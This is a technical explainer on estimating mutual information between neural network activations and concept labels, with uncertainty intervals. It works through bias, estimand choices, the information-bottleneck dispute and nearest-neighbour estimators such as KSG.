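# Estimating mutual information between neural network activations and human-labelled concepts with uncertainty

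## What mutual information says about an activation and a concept

Mutual information (MI) measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other, as the average reduction in uncertainty about one that comes from knowing the other. It is measured in bits if the logarithm in its definition has base 2 and in nats if the base is e; 1 bit is about 0.693 nats. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 in his theory of communication, and Robert Fano later named it. Researchers use it to measure how much knowing a number inside an artificial neural network reduces uncertainty about something people can recognise and name, such as whether a photograph contains a wheel.

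*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for neurons that respond to a single concept and to nothing else, which neuroscientists call grandmother cells. The network it studies is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner gave TabPFN records of emergency-department visits and estimated the mutual information between each neuron's activation and the diagnostic codes on those records. They found a few moderately selective neurons and no grandmother cells.

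MI suits a search like this because it assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship. But an analyst has to estimate it from a finite sample, and the estimate is hard to use without some idea of how wrong it might be.

### The data and the definition

The analyst starts with n inputs, such as photographs. For each input, the network produces an activation T, which is one number if the analyst records a single neuron and a vector if the analyst records a whole layer. People have also given each input a concept label C, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a tool for exploring TabPFN, arranges this kind of data in two tables with one row per input. One table has a column for each neuron and the other has a column for each concept. Each pair of a neuron and a concept has its own MI.

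Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. For a label with prevalence p, meaning that the concept is present in a share p of inputs, it is

H(C) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a two-valued concept label is highest, at 1 bit, when the concept is present half the time, and zero when the concept is always or never present.

Now suppose the activation takes the value t. Among inputs with that activation the concept has some probability P(C = 1 | T = t), usually different from p, and the same formula turns this probability into an entropy, H(C | T = t). The conditional entropy H(C|T) is the average of these entropies over all activations, weighted by the density f(t) with which they occur:

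H(C|T) = ∫ f(t) H(C | T = t) dt.

MI is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

I(T;C) = H(C) − H(C|T).

Mutual information (MI) is the average reduction in uncertainty about the concept, but a particular activation can leave an observer less certain than before. This example adapts one from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* to a neuron. A concept is present in three quarters of inputs, so its entropy H(C) is 0.811 bits. The neuron fires on half of all inputs. Whenever it fires, the concept is present, so no uncertainty remains. When it doesn't fire, the concept is present half the time, so the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, which gives an MI of 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

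The calculation starts from the label because a continuous activation has only a differential entropy, which can be negative and which changes if you multiply every activation by 10. The label's entropy has neither problem. An equivalent formula starts from the activations and defines MI as the average, over inputs, of log₂ [f(t|c) / f(t)], where f(t|c) is the density of activations among inputs with label c. Many estimators use this second form.

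### Properties that estimates rely on

MI is never negative, and it is zero only when activation and label are independent. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, stresses that MI detects any relationship, whether in the means, the variances or higher moments. For example, a neuron's activation might average zero both with and without the concept but vary more when the concept is present. Its MI with the label would then be positive even though their correlation is zero.

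MI also cannot exceed H(C), because an activation cannot remove more uncertainty about the concept than there was. A neuron reaches this limit only if its activations when the concept is present do not overlap with its activations when the concept is absent.

Invertible transformations of the activations, such as shifting, rescaling or exponentiating them, or rotating the vector of a whole layer, leave the true MI unchanged. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves this for every continuous one-to-one mapping. However, an estimate from a finite sample may change under these transformations.

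Transformations that cannot be undone are another matter. Suppose Z is some quantity that depends on the label only through T, such as a rounded version of T or T with unrelated noise added. The data-processing inequality then states that I(Z;C) ≤ I(T;C). The proof is short. The information that T and Z jointly hold about C splits in two ways:

I(T;C) + I(Z;C|T) = I(Z;C) + I(T;C|Z).

The second term on the left is zero because Z adds nothing about the label once T is known. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. Processing can lose information about a concept but cannot add any, which limits how much of it a later layer can hold.

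### One neuron, worked through

For example, a concept might be present in half of all inputs, and a neuron's activation might have mean +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. In each case the activation is normally distributed with variance 1, so the two distributions overlap a good deal.

H(C) is 1 bit. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the concept at each activation as P(C = 1 | T = t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2t)). At t = 0 this is one half, and the full bit of uncertainty remains. At t = 1 the probability is 0.88 and the remaining entropy 0.53 bits; at t = 2 the figures are 0.98 and 0.13. Negative activations mirror these. No closed formula exists for the average, so it takes numerical integration: multiply the entropy at each point of a fine grid by the density there, then sum. The result is H(C|T) ≈ 0.514 bits. Hence

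I(T;C) ≈ 0.486 bits, or 0.337 nats.

This calculation is standard in communication engineering, because the neuron is formally the same as a noisy line carrying a signal of +1 or −1. *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* gives the integral for any signal-to-noise ratio, which is 1 for the neuron here. It also shows that for weak signals MI is about half that ratio, in nats. A neuron with means of +0.1 and −0.1 has a ratio of 0.01, so its MI is only about 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits. For neurons this weak, even small errors can be larger than the MI.

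More familiar measures describe the same neuron differently. The best possible classifier guesses "present" whenever the activation is above zero, and it is right 84.1% of the time. The correlation between activation and label is 0.71. Neither number determines the MI, as some variations on the neuron show:

| Activation | Best accuracy | Correlation with label | MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, the original neuron | 84.1% | 0.71 | 0.486 |
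| The exponential of T | 84.1% | 0.42 | 0.486 |
| T with negative values set to zero | 84.1% | 0.62 | 0.427 |
| Only the sign of T | 84.1% | 0.68 | 0.369 |
| A different neuron: +1 or −1, always correct, on 68.3% of inputs, and 0 on the rest | 84.1% | 0.83 | 0.683 |

Taking the exponential of the activation lowers the correlation but doesn't change the MI, because the exponential is invertible. Setting negative values to zero, which many networks do after each layer, erases the difference between slightly and strongly negative activations. Keeping only the sign also erases differences in strength among positive activations. The sign can be computed from the zeroed activation, so it must contain less information, yet keeping only the sign raises the correlation from 0.62 to 0.68.

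Accuracy is 84.1% in every row because it counts only whether the best guess is right. MI also depends on how confident each guess can be. The last neuron determines the concept on two thirds of inputs and gives no information about it on the rest, which removes more uncertainty on average than being moderately reliable on every input. For a balanced concept, a best accuracy of 84.1% is compatible with any MI from 0.369 to 0.683 bits, and the last two rows are the two extremes.

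### Rare concepts

A concept present in 1% of inputs has an entropy of about 0.081 bits, which is the most information any neuron or layer could carry about it. The entropy is low because always answering "absent" is correct 99% of the time. That answer doesn't use the activation, so accuracy on a rare concept can be high even when the MI is zero.

Prevalence can change the MI substantially even when the neuron responds to the concept in the same way. If the example neuron's two bell curves stay the same but the prevalence drops from 50% to 1%, the MI falls from 0.486 bits to about 0.027 bits, a third of the new ceiling. Ranking concepts by raw MI therefore tends to put common ones at the top.

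Real label sets usually include rare concepts. In the hospital data that Knauer and colleagues used, a large fraction of the finer diagnostic codes had very few cases, sometimes only one. They dropped codes with a prevalence under 100 and reported a normalised MI that runs from 0 to 1. Normalising makes concepts easier to compare, but estimates for rare concepts are still unreliable because there are so few positive cases.

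### Estimates and their errors

The figures for the example neuron are exact, apart from rounding, because both of its bell curves are known. With a real network, the analyst doesn't know the curves and has only n pairs of activations and labels. An estimator is a rule for calculating an estimate of the mutual information from those pairs, so the estimate varies with the sample of inputs.

Variance describes this scatter from sample to sample, which is not small even in ideal conditions. An analyst who knew both bell curves would only have to average log₂ [f(t|c) / f(t)] over the sample. In the example, that logarithm has a standard deviation of about 0.81 bits across inputs, so with 200 inputs the average scatters around 0.486 bits with a standard deviation of 0.81/√200, or about 0.057 bits. Halving that standard deviation takes 800 inputs.

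Bias is the difference between an estimator's average result and the true value. It arises when the analyst has to estimate the curves from the same sample. The oldest method sorts the activations into bins and counts the labels in each. Ross tested it on simulated data with known MI and found that it overestimates when bins hold few points and underestimates when they hold many. With one input per bin, every bin appears to determine the label perfectly, so the estimate equals H(C) regardless of the true MI. With everything in one bin, the estimate is zero. Between these extremes, when a two-valued label is independent of the activation, a standard approximation for the bias is (number of bins − 1)/(2n) nats. With 20 bins and 200 inputs, that is about 0.07 bits, although the true MI is zero.

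A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that would capture the true MI in 95% of repetitions of the study, each with fresh inputs. The idealised analyst can build one by going 1.96 standard deviations, about 0.11 bits, to either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.43 bits would give an interval from 0.32 to 0.54 bits. The 95% describes the procedure, so it is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true MI.

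A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible relationships between T and C, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability for the MI. Under the chosen prior and model, the MI has a 95% probability of lying in that range, which is how many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval. Credible intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true MI in 95% of repeated studies.

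Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and intervals are calibrated when their coverage matches the stated level. Checking coverage requires knowing the true value, so researchers run the method on many data sets simulated from a model like the two-curve neuron and count how many intervals contain it.

A confidence interval's coverage can fall below its stated level because the method underestimates the variance. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Golchian and Wright, 2025) found that filling in each missing value once and treating it as real made the variance estimates too small. In most cases, only multiple imputation, which fills in each missing value several times and includes the differences in the variance estimate, came close to the stated coverage.

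When an estimator is biased, more data can make its confidence intervals less likely to contain the true value. Suppose an estimator runs 0.07 bits too high on average and has the same scatter as the idealised analyst's estimates. With 200 inputs, its nominal 95% intervals contain the true value about 77% of the time. With 2,000 inputs and the same bias, they contain it about 3% of the time, because the intervals are much narrower but still centred too high.

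### Why a ranking needs intervals

Suppose one neuron has an estimate of 0.49 bits and another 0.43, each from its own sample of 200 inputs. These estimates alone are not enough to conclude that the first neuron carries more information. If both were copies of the example neuron, with the same true MI, their estimates would still differ by 0.06 bits or more in nearly half of all repetitions, even when the idealised analyst makes the estimates. To compare the two neurons, the analyst needs an interval for the difference.

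Searching through many neurons makes this worse, because noise has usually raised the highest estimate. If 2,304 neurons (the number in the version of TabPFN that Knauer and Rodner studied) all had a true MI of 0.486 bits, and their estimates had independent noise, the highest estimate from 200 inputs would typically be about 0.2 bits too high.

Their score does not guard against this. To compute it, they rank neurons by estimated MI for a concept, divide each neuron's rank by the total number of neurons, and take the negative logarithm. A neuron that ranks first alone gets the maximum score of 7.74, however small its lead. In one of their four tasks, the selected neuron had this maximum score for transport accidents but a combined p-value of 1.00. They list as a limitation that their significance tests do not account for variation due to scarce data.

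Others have raised the same concern about interpretability in general. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a study of methods for finding circuits inside networks, warns that unstable point estimates can produce unjustified confidence in a model's safety. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that every interpretability finding is a statistical estimate and should be reported with its uncertainty. As a demonstration, it tested a language model with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activation patterns correlated significantly with sentiment at the usual 5% level, but not after correction for the number of patterns tested.

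Knauer and colleagues make such a correction in the later tool. They also replace the earlier test with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times and checks how often the shuffled labels score at least as high as the real ones. This is a clear improvement, but a p-value doesn't give a range for how strongly a neuron and a concept are related, as an interval would. A small p-value is evidence only that they are related, and as Ross points out, with enough data even a very slight relationship will produce one.

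One of their examples shows the difference. A neuron in TabPFN's first layer has a high normalised MI with the code for disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. Its normalised MI with the related code for volume depletion is 0.12 lower, which they interpret as a sign that the neuron distinguishes between the two. The p-values support a link with the first code, but they report no interval for the gap, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain in a new sample of patients.

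## Choosing the activations, the labels and the quantity to estimate

I(T;C) is defined only once the analyst has specified the activations T, which inputs to include and how people assign the labels C. These choices determine the estimand, the quantity to be estimated. Two analysts who make different choices can therefore get different values even if both estimates are accurate.

### Neurons, directions and layers

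The simplest choice of T is the activation of one neuron, which is one number per input. A direction, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer, also gives one number per input. An analyst can also use several such sums, such as the first few principal components, along which the activations vary most. The last option is to use the whole layer as a vector. Neurons, directions and components are all functions of the layer, so by the data-processing inequality none of them has more information about the concept than the layer does.

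Single neurons can have much less information about a concept than the whole layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron A is the earlier example, with means of ±1 and noise of variance 1. Neuron B has a mean of zero whether the concept is present or absent, and its noise also has variance 1 and has a correlation of 0.71 with A's. B alone has no information about the concept, so an analyst who ranked neurons one at a time would discard it. But subtracting 0.71 times B from A halves the noise variance without changing the signal, which raises the MI from 0.486 to 0.72 bits.

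That subtraction gives the Fisher discriminant, the direction that best separates two classes relative to the spread within each. A simpler option is the mean difference, which points from the average activation without the concept to the average with it. In the two-neuron layer, the mean difference is just A. In three language models, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions ranging from a version of the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference. They used each direction to detect truthfulness or sentiment, and added it to the activations to change the model's behaviour. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for changing behaviour was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. So a direction with high MI is good for detecting a concept, but not necessarily the best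 one for changing the model's behaviour.

Choosing a direction also requires its own data. If a layer has at least as many neurons as inputs, some direction will almost always separate the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. An MI estimate from the same inputs could then reach H(C) when the true MI is zero. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions on one subset of the data and evaluated them on others, and an MI estimate needs the same split. The estimand is then the MI for the chosen direction, which may be lower than the MI for the best one.

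### Token positions and pooling

A language model produces a vector of activations for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the label describes a whole text, the analyst has to pick one token's vector or combine several. The last token is a common choice because most language models process text from left to right, so only the last token's activations can depend on the full text. Mean pooling averages each neuron's activations over the tokens, and max pooling takes the highest.

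Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the example neuron responds to the concept at only one of them, with independent noise of variance 1 at every token. The MI at that token is 0.486 bits. Averaging activations over the text shrinks the signal from ±1 to ±0.01 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only from 1 to 0.1, so the MI falls to 0.007 bits. If the neuron responded at every token, the averaged signal would stay at ±1 and the MI would be almost 1 bit.

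This may be why published comparisons differ on which method is best. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token beat max pooling for both concepts in all three models. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in sentences, while max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

The order of pooling and scoring also matters. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a probe that computes a score at each token and then takes the highest. Max pooling each neuron before scoring can give a different result. If two neurons have activations (1, 0) at one token and (0, 1) at the next, their sum is 1 at each token, but pooling first gives (1, 1) and a sum of 2. With mean pooling the order makes no difference. The same questions arise for image networks, with image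 patches in place of tokens.

### The input distribution

MI is an average over inputs, so it depends on where the inputs come from. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained probes to predict from activations whether a language model's answer was correct. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one simple probe scored 0.63 on data like its training data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they trained it on different tasks, it scored 0.35. Linear probes trained separately on each data set could still do well, because the activations still contained the information but its relationship to them had changed.

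Pooling such data sets can hide information. If the example neuron has its usual means in one data set and the opposite means in another, its MI is 0.486 bits in each. In an equal mixture of the two, its MI is zero, because a high activation is as likely with the concept as without it.

Pooling sources can also create information. Suppose a concept appears in 80% of news articles and 20% of forum posts, and a neuron is always high for news and always low for forum posts. The neuron never varies within either source, so its MI with the concept is zero there. In an equal mixture, the MI is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, entirely because the neuron's activation differs between the sources. To exclude this, an analyst can estimate the conditional MI, I(T;C|S), where S is the source. This is the average of the MI within each source, which is zero here.

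### Why a whole layer's information may be flat

Most networks are deterministic, which means that they compute the same activations every time they receive the same input. Each layer depends on the concept only through the input X, and on X only through the layer before it. The data-processing inequality therefore gives

I(X;C) ≥ I(T₁;C) ≥ I(T₂;C) ≥ …,

where T₁ and T₂ are the first and second layers. No later layer can gain information about C. Invertible layers don't lose any either, so in a network made of them every layer has exactly I(X;C). And if the input settles the label, this is H(C), the maximum.

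Language models come close to this case. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts to a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, and rounding the activations coarsely can break the result.

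The theorem holds for networks with random weights as well as trained ones. In both, if the text determines a concept, the true MI between that concept and the whole last-token vector is H(C) at every layer. Comparing the true MI across layers therefore cannot show where the concept emerges.

Estimates are rarely flat. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed about 20 studies that tracked MI during training, and found several whose estimates violated the data-processing inequality. He also describes a network that classified 96.93% of handwritten digits correctly while the estimated MI between its last layer and the digit was about 1 bit. That can't be right. For ten equally common classes and an error rate e, Fano's inequality puts the MI at no less than

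log₂ 10 − H(e) − e log₂ 9,

where H(e) is the entropy of a two-valued variable with probability e. With e = 0.0307, the minimum is about 3.03 bits. Geiger attributes the discrepancy to badly chosen settings or too little data.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

The best-known argument over such estimates began in 2017, when Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby trained small networks and tracked each layer's MI with the label and its MI with the input, I(T;X). They reported that I(T;X) first rose and then slowly fell. They called the fall compression and proposed that it explains why networks perform well on new data. Their idea drew on the information bottleneck, a theory of how to keep only the information in an input that is relevant to a task.

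In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues objected that I(T;X) is generally infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs. Each further binary digit of an activation T can reveal up to one more bit about the input X, and a real number has infinitely many digits. Formally, I(T;X) = h(T) − h(T|X), where h is differential entropy. X determines T exactly, so h(T|X) is minus infinity.

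A concept label doesn't have this problem, because I(T;C) stays below the ceiling of H(C) however many digits of the activation anyone reads.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby obtained finite values by sorting each neuron's activations into 30 bins. Saxe and colleagues showed the effect of this binning on a single neuron that multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh, a function that flattens out at −1 and +1. As the weight grows, the binned information first rises, then falls towards 1 bit as nearly all activations land in the two outermost bins. With ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, the binned information keeps rising. In full networks, they found compression with tanh but not with ReLU. When they narrowed the bins near −1 and +1 in the tanh network, the compression disappeared from most layers. With bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, the information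 in most layers stayed at 12 bits, the entropy of the 4,096 equally likely inputs.

A better estimator would not settle the dispute over Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's work, because the true mutual information is infinite or, for a finite set of inputs, usually constant. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby defended their work while the conference was still reviewing the critique. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), they wrote that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly".

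Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the binned curves had been measuring clustering. In a deterministic network, the MI between the input and the binned activations equals the entropy of the binned activations, which is low when activations crowd into a few bins. To get a finite MI that changes during training, they trained networks with noise added to every hidden neuron. I(T;X) fell in some of these networks as the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together. When they constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, this compression disappeared and the network did better on new data.

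Saxe and colleagues were right that the measurement method shaped the curves, but their finding about ReLU was less general, since Geiger's review includes later work reporting compression in some ReLU networks. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided infinite mutual information by training 375 networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Compression was common but did not consistently go with better performance on new data. Even with binary neurons, they could study only narrow layers, because 10,000 images are enough to estimate mutual information for about ten neurons.

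### Noise and bins change the estimand

Although I(T;C) is finite, the same techniques also alter estimates of information about a concept. An analyst who adds noise Z to the activations estimates I(T + Z;C), and one who sorts them into bins estimates I(bin(T);C). By the data-processing inequality neither can exceed I(T;C). How far they fall below it depends on the units of the activation, as the example neuron shows when the added noise is normal with variance 1:

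| Activation | True MI (bits) | MI after adding noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| T divided by 10 | 0.486 | 0.007 |
| T | 0.486 | 0.290 |
| T multiplied by 10 | 0.486 | 0.483 |

If one layer contains T and the next multiplies it by 10, information about the concept seems to rise from 0.290 to 0.483 bits. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the noise added to the first layer isn't passed on to the second. Saxe and colleagues make the same point about I(T;X) with a linear network, where shrinking the first weight and enlarging the second by the same factor changes the measured MI but leaves every output unchanged.

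Estimates from fixed-width bins can also change under an increasing transformation of the activations. Bins that each hold an equal share of the inputs avoid this for a single neuron, because the transformation leaves every input in its bin, but they still discard differences within bins. Geiger concludes that results from different estimators are not directly comparable, even when their graphs have the same axis labels.

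### Quantities that can vary between layers

One response is to make the noise part of the estimand and state its size. If the network itself runs with the noise, as in Goldfeld and colleagues' experiments, the MI is a property of that network and obeys the data-processing inequality. But the noise has to be small to preserve accuracy. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their network made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5.

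An analyst can instead add noise to the activations only when measuring the mutual information. The result is the information that remains after adding noise of that size. It helps to set the noise in proportion to each neuron's standard deviation, so that rescaling a neuron doesn't change the result, although rotating the layer still does.

Another response is to study a neuron, a direction or a few components. Their MI with the concept can rise from layer to layer without violating the data-processing inequality. For example, a concept spread over many neurons in one layer may be encoded in a single neuron in the next, which then has higher MI with the concept than any single neuron in the earlier layer.

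In principle, even one neuron's exact activation could identify the input, because a deterministic network can store information in arbitrarily small differences between activations. The calculation for the example neuron avoided this problem by treating activations as draws from smooth densities that overlap for inputs with and without the concept. This model is usually reasonable for one neuron, because a few thousand inputs cover the range of activations densely enough to show the shape of the densities. In a layer of thousands of neurons, the inputs' activations are so far apart that the data barely constrain the densities.

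Instead of MI, one can estimate usable information, which is how much a reader of limited ability can extract about the concept from the activations. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high MI with an opponent's plans but are little use to anyone who can't decrypt them. Usable information can increase from layer to layer, because computation can make a concept easier to extract.

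### Errors in the labels

Suppose that a concept is present in half of all inputs and that annotators record the wrong label 10% of the time, at random. Call the recorded label C′. Someone who knows C′ knows the true label with probability 0.9, so the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits,

and I(C;C′) ≈ 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Since the errors are random, the activation is related to C′ only through C. The data-processing inequality then gives I(T;C′) ≤ 0.531 bits. A neuron that identified the true concept perfectly would reach this ceiling and go no higher.

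The example neuron drops from 0.486 to about 0.281 bits. Dividing by the ceiling does not repair the damage, because 0.281/0.531 is 0.53, which is too high. If the error rate is known, a better correction works on the probabilities. At each activation t,

P(C′ = 1 | t) = 0.1 + 0.8 P(C = 1 | t),

so the analyst can solve for the probability of the true label and compute the MI from that. The division by 0.8 enlarges any error in the estimated probabilities.

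Repeated annotation makes it possible to estimate the error rate and to reduce errors. Two annotators who each make independent errors 10% of the time will disagree on 18% of inputs, so the error rate can be estimated from the disagreement rate. A majority vote of three such annotators is wrong only 2.8% of the time, which raises the ceiling to about 0.82 bits.

None of this holds if the errors depend on the input. Annotators might mark a wheel as present whenever they see a car, even when the wheels are out of view. A neuron that responds to cars could have more information about the recorded label than about actual wheels, and adding annotators with the same habit would not help. An estimate well above 0.531 bits would suggest that the errors are not random, that the error rate is lower than assumed, or that the estimator has fitted the particular mistakes in the sample.

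Some studies take their labels from software, which makes C a different variable again. Stacey and colleagues scored the correctness of answers in several ways. For long answers on unfamiliar data sets, the same probe scored 0.03 against one automatic measure and 0.14 when a language model judged correctness.

### Inputs that are not independent

Formulas for the error of an estimate usually assume independent observations, but tokens from one document are dependent because they share a topic and an author, and the model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it. If the analyst draws documents at random, the document is the independent unit.

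To see what this does to an interval, take K documents with m tokens each, and suppose that any two tokens from the same document have correlation r in the quantity being averaged. If s² is the variance of that quantity for one token, the variance of the average is

(s² / Km) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The first factor is the usual formula for Km independent observations. The second is the correction that an analyst who ignores documents leaves out.

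The idealised analyst from earlier, who knows both of the example neuron's bell curves, averages a quantity with a standard deviation of 0.81 bits. With 100 tokens from each of 100 documents, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.0081 bits and a 95% interval of ±0.016 bits. If r is only 0.1, the correction factor is 10.9, so the true standard error is 0.027 bits and the interval should be ±0.052 bits. The 10,000 tokens then give the same precision as about 917 independent ones, and the ±0.016 interval would contain the true MI only about 45% of the time.

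Collecting more tokens from the same documents makes the interval more misleading. With 200 tokens per document, the standard error from the usual formula falls to 0.0057 bits, while the true standard error stays at about 0.026 bits. Doubling the number of documents would reduce the true standard error by about 30%.

The estimate can also be too high when every token inherits its document's label. With only ten documents, five of which have the concept, a group of neurons that merely identifies the document will appear to have a full bit of information about the concept. Splitting the tokens at random between fitting and testing doesn't reveal this error, because both sets contain the same documents. The analyst has to keep each document whole, both when splitting the data and when resampling it to form a confidence interval.

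The same applies to frames from one video, crops of one photograph or repeated hospital visits by one patient. It also applies to question sets such as TruthfulQA, which Sadeghi and Becker used. Each question in TruthfulQA has several labelled answers, so the question is the unit.

If documents differ in length, the analyst must also choose how to weight them. Sampling uniformly from all tokens gives long documents more weight, while sampling a document first and then a token from it weights every document equally. The two methods produce different input distributions, so the true MI can differ between them.

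## Nearest-neighbour estimators

Binning works poorly even in the easiest case, a single neuron and a single concept, because the best bin width depends on densities the analyst doesn't know. Ross simulated two kinds of data set, each with 10,000 inputs and the same mix of three labels, but with differently shaped distributions of activations. The best bins held about 100 inputs for one kind and about 600 for the other.

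Nearest-neighbour estimators draw an interval around each input's activation, just wide enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. The intervals are therefore narrower where activations are denser.

### From distances to densities

For one of N inputs, let r be the distance from its activation to the k-th nearest other activation. The interval extending r on either side of its activation has length 2r and contains about k/N of the probability, so the density there is about k/(2rN). For a vector of d activations, the interval becomes a ball whose volume is proportional to r^d.

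Estimating entropy requires averaging the logarithm of the density, which introduces an error. The probability inside the interval varies from sample to sample and averages exactly k/N, but the average of its logarithm is lower than log(k/N) because the logarithm is concave. For any continuous density, that average is exactly ψ(k) − ψ(N), where ψ is the digamma function. This function satisfies ψ(1) = −0.577 and ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n, so it stays close to log n for large n. In large samples the correction is 0.58 nats for k = 1 and 0.13 nats for k = 4. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Fixed-k Nearest Neighbor Density Functional Estimators* (Singh and Póczos, 2016) explains that correcting for this error lets the analyst keep k fixed as the sample grows, whereas k would otherwise have to grow too.

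Kozachenko and Leonenko published the resulting entropy estimator in 1987:

Ĥ(T) = ψ(N) − ψ(k) + log c + (d/N) Σ log(2rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the distance for input i and c is the volume of a ball of diameter 1. For a single neuron, d and c are both 1. The only approximation is that the density is constant inside each ball.

### Why separate entropies leave a bias

Suppose annotators rate how positive a film review is on a continuous scale, instead of marking a concept as present or absent. The MI between the activation T and the rating Y is h(T) + h(Y) − h(T,Y), so an analyst could estimate each entropy with the Kozachenko-Leonenko formula and combine the results.

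The errors in the three entropy estimates don't cancel because the estimates use very different distances. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 0.005 away in the square, but about 0.00005 away along either side alone. The density is less likely to be constant over the larger distance, so the joint entropy estimate has a larger error than the other two.

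Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, proposed in 2004 to use one distance for all three. Their estimator, known as KSG, measures the distance between two inputs as the larger of their difference in activation and their difference in rating. For each input, the analyst finds the distance r to the k-th nearest neighbour. Then the analyst counts the other inputs whose activation differs by less than r, whatever their rating, and calls this number n_T. The count n_Y does the same for ratings. The estimate is

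Î(T;Y) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − mean[ψ(n_T + 1) + ψ(n_Y + 1)],

with the mean taken over all inputs.

The formula combines estimates of three log probabilities. ψ(k) − ψ(N) estimates the log probability of a square around the input that extends to the k-th neighbour. ψ(n_T + 1) − ψ(N) estimates it for the vertical strip containing that square, and ψ(n_Y + 1) − ψ(N) for the horizontal strip. Subtracting the two strip estimates from the square's estimate gives the formula, and the side lengths cancel because the square and strips share them.

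For example, with 10,000 inputs and k = 4, each strip contains about 200 inputs if activation and rating are independent, and the estimate is roughly log(4 × 10,000 / 200²) = 0. If each strip contains only 20 inputs, the estimate is about log 100, or 4.6 nats.

The square's size matches the distance to the k-th neighbour in only one direction, because that neighbour lies on just one of the square's edges. Kraskov and colleagues also give a version that uses a rectangle instead, and the two versions usually give very similar results.

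*Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (Gao, Oh and Viswanath, 2016) gave the first proof that KSG approaches the true MI as the sample grows, twelve years after KSG was introduced. The proof assumes smooth densities. For a version of KSG that discards unusually large distances, the paper also shows that the typical error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, when both variables are single numbers. Its error bounds for KSG and for estimating the three entropies separately shrink at the same rate, so the rate can't explain why KSG does better in practice.

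They hypothesise that KSG's advantage comes mainly from an effect they call correlation boosting. An input with an unusually distant neighbour makes the joint entropy look too high. KSG uses the same distance when estimating the entropies of T and Y, so those estimates tend to be too high as well, and subtracting the joint entropy removes much of the error. With 1,024 points spread evenly over a square, the correlation between the errors in the joint entropy and in one of the single-variable entropies was 0.13 for separate estimates and 0.93 for KSG. For independent normal variables, it was 0.46 for separate estimates and 0.68 for KSG. These correlations are good evidence for the hypothesis, but they don't prove it.

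### A continuous activation and a concept label

A concept label has only two values, so distances between labels don't give useful nearest neighbours. Ross's estimator still uses a shared distance, but applies it to MI written as the average of log [f(t|c) / f(t)].

For each input, the analyst finds the k-th nearest neighbour among inputs with the same label and notes its distance. The analyst then counts m, the number of other inputs with any label that lie within that distance, including the k-th neighbour itself. If N_c is the number of inputs with the same label as this one, the interval contains k of the others in its class and m of the others overall. This gives two estimates of the logarithm of a density:

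log f(t|c) ≈ ψ(k) − ψ(N_c) − log(2r)

log f(t) ≈ ψ(m) − ψ(N) − log(2r)

Subtracting the second from the first removes the distance r, and averaging over inputs gives

Î(T;C) = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − mean ψ(N_c) − mean ψ(m).

An input surrounded by its own class has m close to k and raises the estimate, but m grows and the estimate falls as more of the input's neighbours belong to the other class.

Sharing the interval also helps at the edges of the data. If no activation can fall below some value, half the interval around an input at that value is empty, so both density estimates are about half their true values. An entropy estimate would be wrong there, but the errors cancel in the ratio of the densities.

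### Eight inputs by hand

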